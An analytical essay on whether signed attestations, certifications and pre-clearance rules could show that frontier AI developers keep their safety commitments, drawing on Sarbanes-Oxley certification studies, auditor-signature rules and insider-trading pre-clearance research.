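# Employee Attestation and Certification as Evidence of AI Developers' Compliance

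## What a signed statement can show about an AI developer

An attestation is a signed statement by a named person that something is true or that somebody has done it. Regulators lean on attestations where they cannot inspect conduct directly, or would rather not. Chief executives sign for their companies' accounts, British banks sign each year for the fitness of certain staff, and foreign buyers sign for what they will do with controlled goods. The same tool has now come up for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, one of those companies, has proposed transparency rules under which each developer would name an officer responsible for its safety commitments and "confirm separately" that it has implemented them. (Computer engineers also use the word "attestation" for a cryptographic check on hardware, which is unrelated.)

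Developers make the commitments in a safety framework, a published document describing how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could significantly help someone with a basic science background make a biological weapon. The developer promises to test its models against those thresholds. It also promises to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft and to add safeguards against misuse before release. Nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve promise some internal or external oversight.

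A signed statement that a company has followed its safety framework needs to name the version, the date and the particular promise, because these frameworks change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Version 3.0 had added a public roadmap of safety goals, which GovAI noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company describes as "no hard commitments". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model nears a danger threshold.

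Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether a developer keeps these promises. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which weakens the grades it gives them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a bad test result. Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026) that California law binds large developers to their own frameworks. This does not make it easier for outsiders to see whether developers comply.

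In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, into effect. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the company had narrowed the requirement about a week earlier, so that ASL-3 no longer had to withstand theft by an employee who had any access to systems that process the model weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Whether it was minor depends largely on what share of employees had that access. Outsiders did not know the share, but someone at the company with the access list could presumably have calculated it.

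Signed statements can draw on what staff know about a company from the inside. A security engineer knows who can reach the weights, an evaluator knows which tests ran before a release and which were postponed, and a manager who sat in the release meeting knows whether anyone objected. But each sees only part of the company, and they all work for it. The alternative is independent verification, in which someone outside the organization checks with access to the underlying records, systems and people. Brundage and colleagues favor this, and are skeptical of companies "checking their own homework". They grade audits on four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level, and they judge that the upper two levels are not yet feasible. Signed statements are cheaper than such audits and available now.

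### What regulators ask people to sign or do

A certification is an attestation that a law or rule requires in a set form, usually with a penalty for falsehood. A fitness certificate is an employer's yearly statement that an employee is fit for a role. Senior people who sign for large organizations often rely on sub-certifications, which are statements by junior managers. An AI company's chief executive could not personally check that every dangerous-capability test took place, so they could honestly sign a statement that the tests were done only by relying on signed statements from people below them.

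Signed statements usually come with two other measures, pre-clearance and mandatory training. Pre-clearance requires a person to get permission from a designated colleague or official before acting. Bank employees ask before buying shares, for example, and an AI engineer might have to ask before copying model weights to a new machine. Because the check comes before the act, a refusal can still prevent harm, and the process leaves a log that an investigator can compare with what people did. Pre-clearance cannot stop someone who never asks. Mandatory training is a course that staff must complete, typically with a signature at the end. The company hopes that people who know the rule will follow it, and the signature makes it harder for them to say later that they had never heard of it.

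### Four ways a signature might change conduct

The most familiar reason for a signatory to tell the truth is fear of punishment. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but the person who signed can't treat a prison sentence or the end of a career that way. Even a severe penalty does little, though, unless the signatory believes that someone might discover the falsehood and that the penalty would follow.

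A careful signatory also checks the facts before signing. Suppose a head of security must sign a statement that only forty named people can access a model's weights. The head of security asks for the current list, finds fifty-five names on it, and removes fifteen. The company is now closer to keeping its promise, although nobody had lied or much feared prosecution. Prompting such checks may be the most useful thing a signature does, but it depends heavily on the wording. A request to confirm "appropriate security" would not have led anyone to check the list. Even with specific wording, the checks can be reduced to collecting forms if each manager signs because the manager below has signed.

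An employee can also refuse to sign, which forces colleagues to ask why and may stop a release if the company's rules require the signature first. But refusal only works if the employee can refuse without losing their job and the company can't quietly give the form to someone more willing to sign. Outsiders learn nothing from a refusal unless they hear about it.

Finally, a signature creates a record of who claimed what, in which words, and on which date. After an accident, executives can no longer say that the claim was a loose summary by the press office. The record can help prevent a breach only if the signatory expects that a prosecutor may one day read it.

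### The argument that signatures only move blame

All of that assumes that the company, or at least the signatory, wants to find the company's failures. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), assumes that some companies don't. American law reduces or removes a company's liability if it can point to an "effective" internal compliance program: an ethics code, training, monitoring, a reporting line. Under the federal sentencing guidelines Krawiec examined, a court multiplied a convicted company's base fine by between 0.05 and 4, and an effective program could reduce the fine by up to sixty percent. The outward signs of such a program are easy to imitate, and a court looking back after a violation can hardly tell a real program from an imitation. A company that profits from misconduct therefore has a strong incentive to adopt the outward signs and continue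 the misconduct. Companies with good intentions have to adopt them too, because going without them is legally dangerous.

Signed statements suit this strategy very well because they give the company someone to blame. When the breach surfaces, the company produces the policy the employee signed and presents itself as the victim of a rogue. Krawiec calls this the "scapegoating defense" and notes how often it appeared in trading scandals. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, adds that once a company has passed the risk to its "wayward" agents, it has less reason to take care. On this view, a signing regime can leave the public worse off than no regime, because breaches continue or increase while the organization that could have prevented them faces smaller penalties. At the core of this is a liability shift, which is a change in who gets the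 blame or the punishment without a change in how often breaches occur.

Krawiec's account of the history supports the suspicion about motives. In the 1980s, after revelations of fraud and kickbacks, fifty-five US defense contractors agreed to adopt ethics codes and appoint ethics officers, and they largely succeeded in holding off federal regulators. The 1991 sentencing guidelines closely resembled the contractors' scheme, and business groups had lobbied hard for the discounts the guidelines offered.

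The statistical evidence is thinner. Krawiec found only three large studies of whether programs like those in the guidelines deter lawbreaking, and none showed that they do. One, by M. Cash Mathews, covered actions by four federal agencies against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980. To Mathews's surprise, companies whose codes required employees to sign compliance affidavits had more violations. Another study found more willful and repeated workplace-safety violations at companies with fuller programs. These are correlations, and the causation could easily run the other way if companies in trouble demand more paperwork. Mathews similarly suggested that executives at law-abiding companies may feel no need to persuade anyone of their good name. A later article in the Texas Law Review, *Building Better Compliance*, describes empirical knowledge of corporate legal behavior as much too scant,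 partly because no one routinely collects data on compliance across companies.

Between 1994 and 2001, only two convicted organizations got a lighter sentence for having an effective compliance program, which seems to count against Krawiec's view that organizations use these programs as window-dressing to win leniency. Krawiec replies that courts mostly sentence small organizations, while large ones settle beforehand, and their programs help them considerably in those negotiations. That is plausible, though harder to check. Krawiec also grants that most managers probably mean to prevent violations.

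It also matters who signs a statement and for whose benefit. An engineer's affidavit to an employer protects the employer, while a chief executive's certification to a regulator exposes the person with the most power to fix problems to liability. Krawiec's evidence mostly concerns company programs as a whole and bears more directly on the engineer's affidavit than on the chief executive's certification. An AI developer that collected a policy acknowledgment from every researcher, and nothing from its leadership, would look much like the company Krawiec describes.

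### What the signatory has to know

The law usually punishes a false statement only if the person who made it knew it was false. The main American example is section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which carries up to five years in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant "knowingly and willfully" made a false and material statement about a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. Several of these requirements are easy to meet. The statement doesn't have to be under oath or required by law. It is material if it could have influenced an official decision, even if no official ever read it.

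The hard part is proving what the signer knew. The department tells its prosecutors to prove that defendants knew in a general sense that their conduct was unlawful, even in regions where the courts would accept less. An executive who signs that all required tests took place, relying in good faith on a junior manager's mistaken report, has committed no crime under this section. An executive who asked no questions is in much the same position, so the rule discourages the careful inquiry that makes signatures useful. Several courts have partly addressed this problem through "willful blindness", holding that a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth can count as knowing it. But a prosecutor has to show that the avoidance was deliberate, which is difficult because a busy executive can have many innocent reasons for not reading an appendix.

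A signer may also avoid conviction if the form's wording makes a misleading answer literally true. The manual cites a woman who denied having convictions for any of several listed offenses. She had one for a similar offense that was not on the list, and an appeals court threw out her false-statement conviction because her answer was literally true. Courts read this defense narrowly, but it is a reason to word the form carefully. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, counted 218 prosecutions and 190 convictions under section 1001 across all agencies in fiscal 2026 up to March.

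### How much a signature should change an outsider's mind

A signature is stronger evidence for a claim the more likely people are to sign when the claim is true than when it is false. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. If people are equally likely to sign in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the signature is not evidence either way, however formal the statement.

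An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an outsider thinks it 80% likely that a developer is keeping some particular promise. Suppose 98% of signatories at compliant companies sign (a few refuse out of caution or because the form is badly worded), and 70% of those at non-compliant companies sign as well. Among 1,000 such companies, the numbers come out like this:

| | Sign | Refuse |
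|---|---|---|
| 800 compliant companies | 784 | 16 |
| 200 non-compliant companies | 140 | 60 |
| The same 200, if checks cut false signing to 10% | 20 | 180 |

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 companies are compliant, and that without checks, signatures come from 98% of the compliant companies and 70% of the others. Of the 924 signatures, 784 are true, so a signature raises an outsider's confidence that a company is compliant only from 80% to about 85%. A refusal is far more informative, because only 16 of the 76 refusals come from compliant companies, and confidence drops to about 21%. If checks cut false signing from 70% to 10%, 784 of 804 signatures are true, or about 97.5%. A signature is then 9.8 times as likely to come from a given compliant company as from a given noncompliant one, compared with 1.4 times without checks. The signed form is the same in both cases, so all of the improvement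 comes from what happens to people who sign falsely, or from what they find out before they sign.

A signing rule could also change conduct, and with it the 80% compliance rate itself. If the inquiries it prompted raised compliance to 90%, the outsider who saw a signature could be about 93% confident that the developer had complied, even if the rate of false signing stayed at 70%. A rule that only shifts liability doesn't change the compliance rate or make signatures more truthful.

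The knowledge requirement limits what penalties can do here. Suppose that 100 of the 140 false signatories honestly believed what they signed, and 40 lied. A penalty that deterred all 40 liars would still leave 100 false signatures among 884, and confidence at about 89%. Raising confidence much further would require preventing false signatures by the 100 who did not know, and the threat of prosecution would help with that only if it made them check the facts.

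## Chief executives' certification of company accounts

The longest and best-studied test of personal certification comes from American company accounts. After the frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to certify its reports. They sign two certifications, under separate sections of the Act with different wording and penalties.

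### What the two officers sign

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, set the wording of the section 302 certification in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). With every quarterly and annual report, each officer states that they have reviewed it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission and presents the company's finances fairly. The officers also take responsibility for the company's "disclosure controls", the procedures that bring important information to them in time for the report. They state that they have evaluated those controls (within the previous 90 days, under the original rule) and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in the financial controls and any fraud by management, however small.

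The certification's wording partly deals with the problem of officers who sign without knowing that the accounts are wrong. The statements about the accounts cover only what the officer knows, but those about controls have no such qualifier, so an officer who never evaluated the controls has signed something false even if every figure in the report is right. Mondaq (2014) describes a similar case, in which the SEC alleged that QSGI's chief executive and former finance chief had certified an evaluation of internal controls that they had not carried out.

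Section 906 is a criminal provision and requires a much shorter certificate. Under *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* of the U.S. Code, the officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the securities law and is fair in all material respects. An officer who signs knowing that this is false faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum rises to a $5 million fine and twenty years in prison, four times the maximum prison term for an ordinary false statement to the government.

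The text sets penalties for signing falsely but none for declining to sign. Joe Biden, then a senator, tried to settle the matter in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2003), which put a Justice Department letter on the Senate's record. The department wrote that prosecutors could use existing criminal law against executives who failed to certify. An executive who thinks the accounts are wrong therefore can't safely withhold the certificate, which puts pressure on them to get the accounts corrected or to sign anyway.

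### Sub-certification in practice

Most large companies back the two officers' certificates with sub-certifications, although the Act doesn't require it. The practice spread quickly, and by 2003 over two-thirds of the 555 corporate treasury and finance officials in one survey had to certify the information they supplied (IAS Plus, *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information*, 2003). In Morrison's *Benchmarking* (2018), which summarized answers from about 100 companies, the most common arrangement was 11 to 20 sub-certifiers, but 19% of the companies had 50 or more.

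The latest figures come from a survey of 102 public companies, the basis of EY's *How sub-certification can strengthen disclosure governance*. *Sub-Certifications Are a Common Practice with Significant Variation* (Ervine, 2026) reports that 92% of the companies collect sub-certifications every quarter. Of those that do, 68% use one form for every department and rank, and 78% send it out after the reporting period has ended. Both choices save work but probably make the signatures less valuable. A form that has to suit both a factory accountant and a sales director can't include questions about what each of them specifically knows. Sending it late lets people look back on a complete quarter, as EY points out, but a manager who then finds a problem may have to reopen books that are nearly closed. Because 44% of companies run the process separately from the disclosure committee, which reviews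 what goes into the report, a manager's written reservation might not reach the committee in time, or at all.

FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies preparing their first certificates, warned that sub-certification may shift responsibility to somebody else or leave it unclear who is responsible. Sub-certification may also discourage people from reporting fraud. In an experiment, participants who learned of a superior's fraud felt less responsible for reporting it, and were less inclined to do so, if the superior had signed a sub-certification. This is worrying because junior staff are often the ones who know about a fraud, but the experiment only measured what people said they would do in a hypothetical situation.

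### The sworn statements of August 2002

Shortly before Congress passed the Act, the SEC imposed a similar requirement on the largest companies only, and economists have used it as a natural experiment. On June 27, 2002, in its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements*, the SEC told the top two officers of companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent reports were accurate or to explain under oath why they could not. The order covered 947 companies, most of which had until August 14 to respond. The SEC estimated that a reply would take about 25 hours of work, which is enough time to ask some questions but hardly enough to re-examine the books of a company that size.

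Nearly all the companies certified their accounts. Griffin (2003), in a study with David Lont, counted 695 companies with the August deadline, of which 631 met it. Only 334 of the filings fully met the SEC's rules by the end of the next day, and the rest needed further analysis or information. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, notes that the companies that failed to certify were all either in bankruptcy proceedings or had well-publicized accounting troubles. Investors already distrusted most of them, so a refusal was strong evidence of trouble, but investors learned little from it. The order also didn't lead many companies to correct their accounts. The accounts may have been mostly sound, or the officers may have signed without finding what was wrong with them.

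Economists used share prices to test whether investors learned anything from the signatures. They estimated how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtracted that expected movement from the actual movement on the day of the signature. The difference is called the "abnormal return". If investors had doubted the accounts and the signature reassured them, abnormal returns should be positive on average.

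Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied 688 companies with the August deadline in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* Share prices didn't react significantly when companies certified or when they missed the deadline. Trading volume and volatility didn't change either. The researchers called certification a "non-event", most likely because investors could already tell which companies had reliable earnings.

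Griffin and Lont disagreed with both the result and the method. They argued that the "non-certifiers" mostly filed later, so the comparison was between prompt and slow companies. Bhattacharya and colleagues had also measured volatility against an average that included the days under study, and they had not allowed for earnings announcements on the same dates. Using a different measure, Griffin and Lont found that share prices moved more than usual around certification, but this measure does not show whether prices rose or fell. Griffin read the movement as a sign that investors were uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost companies. On that reading, investors were reacting to the regulation, which is not evidence that they trusted the accounts more.

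Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies that certified by the deadline. The gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell the shares also narrowed, which usually means that traders worry less that the other side knows more than they do. The gains were larger for companies under investigation, companies with aggressive revenue accounting, and clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

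Hirtle studied banks, whose loans and trading positions are hard for outsiders to value. The SEC's order covered 44 bank holding companies. Hirtle dropped four that did little ordinary banking, and excluded a few others from some calculations because other news had moved their shares on the same day.

| Banks | Days measured | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| All banks under the order | Each bank's own certification day | 0.2% to 0.3%, not statistically significant |
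| Banks that certified by August 9 | Each bank's own certification day | 0.8% to 1.0% |
| The first two banks to certify | July 31 | 2.2% to 2.45% |
| Banks that had not yet certified | July 31 | 0.45% to 0.75% |
| All banks under the order | July 31 plus own certification day | 0.85% to 1.0% |
| The 25 next largest banks, outside the order | The same days | No significant return |

Hirtle's explanation is that once two banks had signed, investors guessed that the others would too, so most of the good news reached the market on July 31. The 25 banks outside the order are a useful comparison, because general good news about banking should have lifted their shares as well. But without July 31, the average effect is too small to distinguish from chance.

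One later study deserves much less weight. *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation* (Bai, Hu and Hsiao, 2022) also reports a gain for the 816 companies that filed in the proper form. If certification had no effect, its measure should be around zero, with a spread of about one. The reported average is 127, which is so large that there is probably an error in the calculation. The average was even higher for the five companies that explained why they could not certify.

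These studies probably show that the signatures meant little to investors at most companies, but meant something at companies that investors doubted or had little information about. Bayes' rule also predicts this pattern. A signature that is 1.4 times as likely from an honest company as from a dishonest one raises an investor's confidence from 50% to about 58%, but only from 95% to 96%. However, share prices can only show what investors believed about the signatures, and investors might have been wrong to feel reassured.

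### What happened to the accounts

If certification worked, companies should have reported their results more honestly. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) found signs that they did. Much of a company's yearly profit depends on estimates called accruals, such as how many customers will fail to pay their bills, which managers can adjust to report a better result. After 2002, companies made less use of this discretion to raise reported profits, and they recognized losses more quickly than gains.

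*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) reports a similar decline. Manipulation through accruals rose until 2002 and then fell, but manipulation through real business decisions increased. For example, a company can raise this year's reported profit by cutting its research budget in December or by offering discounts to bring forward next year's sales. Such decisions can damage the business, but the accounts describe them accurately, so a chief executive can honestly certify the accounts. Similarly, an AI developer required to certify that it ran every test in its safety framework could first remove the difficult tests from the framework.

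Even the improvement in accruals is hard to attribute to the signature. The Act applied to all listed companies at about the same time, so there is no comparable group of American listed companies whose executives didn't sign. The Act also required much more than certificates. Under section 404, management must report every year on the company's internal controls, and under the SEC's rules the outside auditor had to attest to that report, according to FindLaw. An auditor who tests the controls may catch an error that a signature would not have prevented. In principle, the early years could help separate the effects of certification from those of the internal-control reports, because the SEC's final rule on the reports (2003) first required them from larger companies for fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2004. But companies had begun preparing before then, and executives had just watched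 Enron and Arthur Andersen collapse, any of which could have made them more careful.

*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that voluntarily included a certificate were less likely to inflate their earnings. This may be because honest companies were more willing to certify. If so, the certificate was informative because it was optional, and a law requiring every company to sign would remove that information.

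### Enforcement

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on all 36 counts, including one of false certification, although the case had looked strong. The fraud came to $2.7 billion, and CNN/Money (2005) reported that five former finance chiefs testified against him.

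Legal experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005) mostly blamed the setting for the acquittal. Scrushy was a local philanthropist with a Christian television program, and the law professor John Coffee thought that a jury in a neutral city would have convicted quickly. The verdict is therefore little evidence about the Act's wording. But the experts also said that jurors who did not believe Scrushy had tried to cheat shareholders would not find that he had knowingly certified false accounts. To win on the certificate, prosecutors anywhere have to prove much the same knowledge that they need for fraud, and if they can prove it, they can charge fraud anyway. Another jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom earlier that year, although he also claimed not to have known about the fraud. Criminal cases over false certificates have remained rare.

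Civil cases should be easier, because the SEC doesn't have to meet the criminal standard of proof. Simpson Thacher's *Rule 13a-14 Provides the SEC with a Cause of Action* (2016) describes a federal appeals court ruling from that year that the SEC can sue an executive for certifying false accounts as well as for failing to certify. In a passage quoted by JD Supra, the court said that nobody can certify "a fact about which one is ignorant". The court also ruled on section 304 of the Act, under which chief executives and finance chiefs may have to repay bonuses after misconduct at the company. It held that the SEC need not show any misconduct by the executives themselves, which gives even honest executives a reason to check the accounts before signing.

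The SEC has made little use of this power. Marc Steinberg, a law professor, and A.B. Steinberg report in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions over false certificates between 2020 and 2024. It brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone. The Steinbergs argue that the rule covers careless certification as well as deliberate lies, yet in more than twenty years the SEC never brought a case based only on careless certification, and apparently brought just one based only on a knowingly false certificate. In the other cases, the certificate was an extra charge in a case about something else, usually fraud, and the defendants mostly ran small companies. The full article describes enforcement against executives of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent" (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025).

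The near-absence of cases about the certificate alone suggests that signing adds little to the risk an executive already runs. The low numbers don't prove neglect, since few executives may sign falsely, and those who lose fraud cases are punished even if the SEC makes little of the certificate. Still, executives at large companies face little practical risk of the twenty-year prison sentence. If certification has made them more careful, it is probably because they overestimated that risk or because signing led them to ask questions.

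### Copying the idea for aircraft

The Act has still inspired similar proposals, including some that would have AI executives certify safety. An earlier one followed the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. In *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety*, published in The Regulatory Review, Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese proposed that the chief executives of aircraft makers should certify the safety of their planes. At Boeing, only lower-level engineers and managers had taken part in certifying the 737 MAX, so a false report could have sent them to prison without changing incentives at the top. As evidence that certification works, Blazer and Coglianese cite a 2006 survey in which 68% of auditors thought it had improved financial reporting. A company director in a similar survey said that "now the CEO also wants a good audit". These opinions are some evidence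 because they come from people close to the process, but they can't separate the effect of the signature from that of the rest of the Act.

Blazer and Coglianese expect the objection that a chief executive can't follow hundreds of technical tests. They reply that no chief executive can follow every bookkeeping entry either. That is fair, but a chief executive who signs the accounts relies on settled accounting rules and an outside auditor who has tested the figures. In a field with neither, a chief executive would have much less basis for signing.

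### Auditors who sign in their own names

Auditors' signatures offer another test. Audit firms traditionally signed reports in the firm's name, so readers did not learn which partner had led the work. Britain began to require the lead partner to sign personally around 2009. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that audits seemed to improve after the change. Companies made less use of suspicious accruals, and auditors more often qualified their approval of the accounts. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with partners doing more work before signing.

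The United States chose a milder rule, under which audit firms have since 2017 named the lead partner in a separate public form, but the partner doesn't have to sign the audit report personally. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared changes at companies affected by the rule with changes at unaffected companies and found little evidence that audits improved.

The British and American results may differ because signing works and naming doesn't. A partner who has to sign a particular report must decide whether to put their name to it, and a form filed afterwards doesn't force that decision. But the difference could also have other causes. The British rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious, and American partners already faced inspections and lawsuits before their names were published. The American result is still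 some evidence that making a name public is not enough.

### Compliance officers' certificates

Since 2022 the US Justice Department has extended certification to chief compliance officers. When it settles a criminal case with a company, it may require the chief compliance officer and the chief executive to certify, as the settlement ends, that the company's compliance program is properly designed and working. Department officials say this is meant to strengthen compliance officers, who can tell colleagues that they will not sign until a problem is fixed.

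Many compliance officers, however, fear that the certificate mainly gives prosecutors and employers someone to blame if misconduct surfaces later. Compliance officers typically don't set the budget, run the sales teams or decide whom to dismiss, so they may have to vouch for a program that others can undermine. This is Krawiec's scapegoating argument applied to a senior employee. The objection is somewhat weaker because the chief executive, who does control the budget, signs the same certificate and is exposed as well. Much depends on what happens to a compliance officer who refuses to sign. The company needs the certificate to end the criminal case, which gives the officer bargaining power but also gives everyone else at the company a strong reason to want a signature.

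## Permission before trading by company insiders and finance staff

Companies try to prevent insider trading through pre-clearance, which requires company insiders and finance staff to get permission before they trade. This control applies before the act, whereas a chief executive certifies a quarter's accounts after the quarter has ended. Insider trading means buying or selling shares while holding important information that the public lacks. Lawyers call such information "material nonpublic information", or inside information for short.

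### How a request works

A finance director who wants to sell 5,000 company shares first checks that the company is not in a blackout period, when insiders may not trade. Blackout periods usually cover the weeks around an earnings announcement. The director then sends a request to the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) or a compliance officer, giving the number of shares and the account and declaring that he or she has no inside information. The reviewer compares the request with what is going on at the company, such as merger talks that the director may not have heard about, and approves or refuses it. Approval usually lasts only a few days, because news can arrive before the sale.

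The employer can check afterwards whether an employee traded without permission, because the broker also has a record of the trade. Officers and directors of American listed companies must report their trades publicly, generally within two business days. Employees of American brokerage firms need their employer's consent to hold an account at another firm, and the employer can ask that firm for duplicate statements. A compliance officer who compares the statements with the log of approvals will notice any unapproved trade, unless the employee used a secret account or a friend's.

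An SEC rule requires American investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's money, to give staff a code of ethics and collect a signed acknowledgment of receipt. Many firms ask for a new one every year. The signature is evidence of little more than receipt. The rule also requires staff who can see clients' trades to report their own trades every quarter and their holdings every year, and a compliance officer can compare those reports with brokerage statements.

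An acknowledged policy can still matter in court. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, allegedly learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation and then bought shares in Incyte, a similar company. *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* (Honigsberg and Jackson, 2026) explains that a judge let the SEC's case proceed partly because Medivation's policy barred employees from using confidential information in personal trading. Pre-clearance limited to Medivation's shares would not have covered the Incyte purchase.

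### Blackout periods and the general counsel's approval

Most companies restrict insiders' trades more tightly than the law does. *Corporate policies restricting trading by insiders* (Bettis, Coles and Lemmon, 2000) found that over 92% of the companies in its sample had their own restrictions and 78% had explicit blackout periods. Insiders bought and sold less during blackouts. People seem to mostly obey a ban with clear dates, but this doesn't show whether they exploit inside information the rest of the time.

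*Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades* (Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor, 2011) provides the best evidence on pre-clearance. It compares companies that required the general counsel's approval for insiders' trades with companies that relied on restricted periods alone. An early draft used the policies of 260 American companies, according to Law Department Management Blog's *General counsel make a difference in corporate governance, specifically insider trading*. About 80% of the companies required approval, and the average restricted period lasted 48 days.

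The study's main measure was how much insiders gained over the 180 days after a trade, adjusted for risk. A sale counted as a gain if the price then fell, because the insider had avoided the loss. Trades that did not need approval earned 0.03% a day, while trades that needed it lost 0.01% a day. The difference over 180 days is 7.2%, or $21,600 on a $300,000 trade. Insiders' net purchases also predicted better-than-expected earnings, but only where the general counsel's approval was not required.

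Restricted periods alone were much less effective. About 24% of all trades took place inside them, although some of these were presumably legitimate, since a general counsel could grant exceptions. Trades inside restricted periods earned 0.06% a day, more than trades outside them. Where the general counsel had to approve trades, those inside restricted periods lost 0.01% a day, a difference of 12.6% over 180 days. Jagolinzer and colleagues largely reproduced the earlier finding that restricted periods reduced insiders' profits in the 1990s, so the periods seem to have become less effective since then.

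Companies chose whether to require approval, so the gap could reflect the kind of company that did. Jagolinzer and colleagues found the requirement more often at companies where insiders had a larger information advantage, even though companies with few secrets worth trading on might have found it easier to adopt. The gap remained when they compared companies with similar advantages. Insiders at the companies that required approval had not earned lower profits in earlier periods, as they might have if companies with unusually honest executives had been keener to adopt it.

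These checks make the result fairly convincing, but they can't rule out every other explanation. A company may start requiring approval at the same time as it hires a stricter general counsel, improves training or appoints a new chief executive. Companies also did not have to publish their trading policies at the time, and those that did may have differed from the rest. Insiders who expected a refusal could have traded through somebody else, in which case their recorded trades would understate their improper trading.

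### Adding a statement and a waiting period

Executives who receive much of their pay in shares often hold inside information, so they need some lawful way to sell. In 2000 the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, which lets an insider set up a trading plan in advance, specifying how many shares a broker will sell and when. An insider who had no inside information when adopting the plan has a defense against a charge of insider trading, even if they learn something important before the sales take place.

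The original rule had no waiting period, so an executive could adopt a plan and sell the same day. The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022. Directors and officers must now state in writing, when they adopt a plan, that they have no inside information and are acting in good faith. They must also wait at least 90 days before the first sale, and longer if the company has not yet reported its results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan. The SEC also restricted overlapping plans and plans for a single trade, and required companies to disclose more about their executives' plans.

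The statement did not prohibit anything new, since executives with inside information already had no defense under the old rule. It only required executives to deny in writing that they had such information. The amendment could therefore help test whether signing affects conduct, but the waiting period began at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, studied 174,634 sales by directors and officers between 2021 and 2024. Where insiders disclosed the date of their plan, the share of plan sales made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. They also measured abnormal returns after insiders sold. Before the amendment, prices tended to fall after plan sales, which suggests that sellers knew of bad news. The table shows the changes after the amendment. A positive figure in the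 first two rows means that insiders avoided less of a loss.

| | Sales under plans | Sales outside plans |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over 30 days | +1.9 points | +0.8 points (weak evidence) |
| Abnormal return over 180 days | +6.3 points | No significant change |
| Chance that a sale came before disappointing earnings | −3.4 points | No significant change |

The contrast with sales outside plans makes it less likely that a rising stock market explains the whole improvement. However, *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading* (Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten, 2025), a study of 158,000 sales, found that the amendment closed the loopholes but executives' abnormal returns did not decline. The paper suggests that some executives had already been restraining themselves, and that others switched to opportunistic trades that the new rule only just allowed.

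Pengfei Ye, Qingsheng Zeng and Cheng Zhang report in *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that the companies that stopped using plans were mostly ones whose earlier plan sales had predicted price falls. Sales under the remaining plans would therefore look less opportunistic even if the insiders still using them traded as before. Kim and colleagues found that insiders who had once sold soon after adopting a plan now used plans less. They did not make noticeably more sales outside plans, but those sales still appeared opportunistic.

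### Whether the statement did anything

None of these studies can separate the effect of the statement from that of the waiting period, because a director or officer who adopts a plan now has to make the statement and wait. The drop in early sales is surely due to the waiting period, since the statement doesn't stop anyone from selling the next day. The fall in profits could be due to either. Under the old rule, prices fell less after a plan sale if it came more than 90 days after the plan was adopted. This suggests that waiting removes much of the advantage, though executives who chose to wait may have been more scrupulous.

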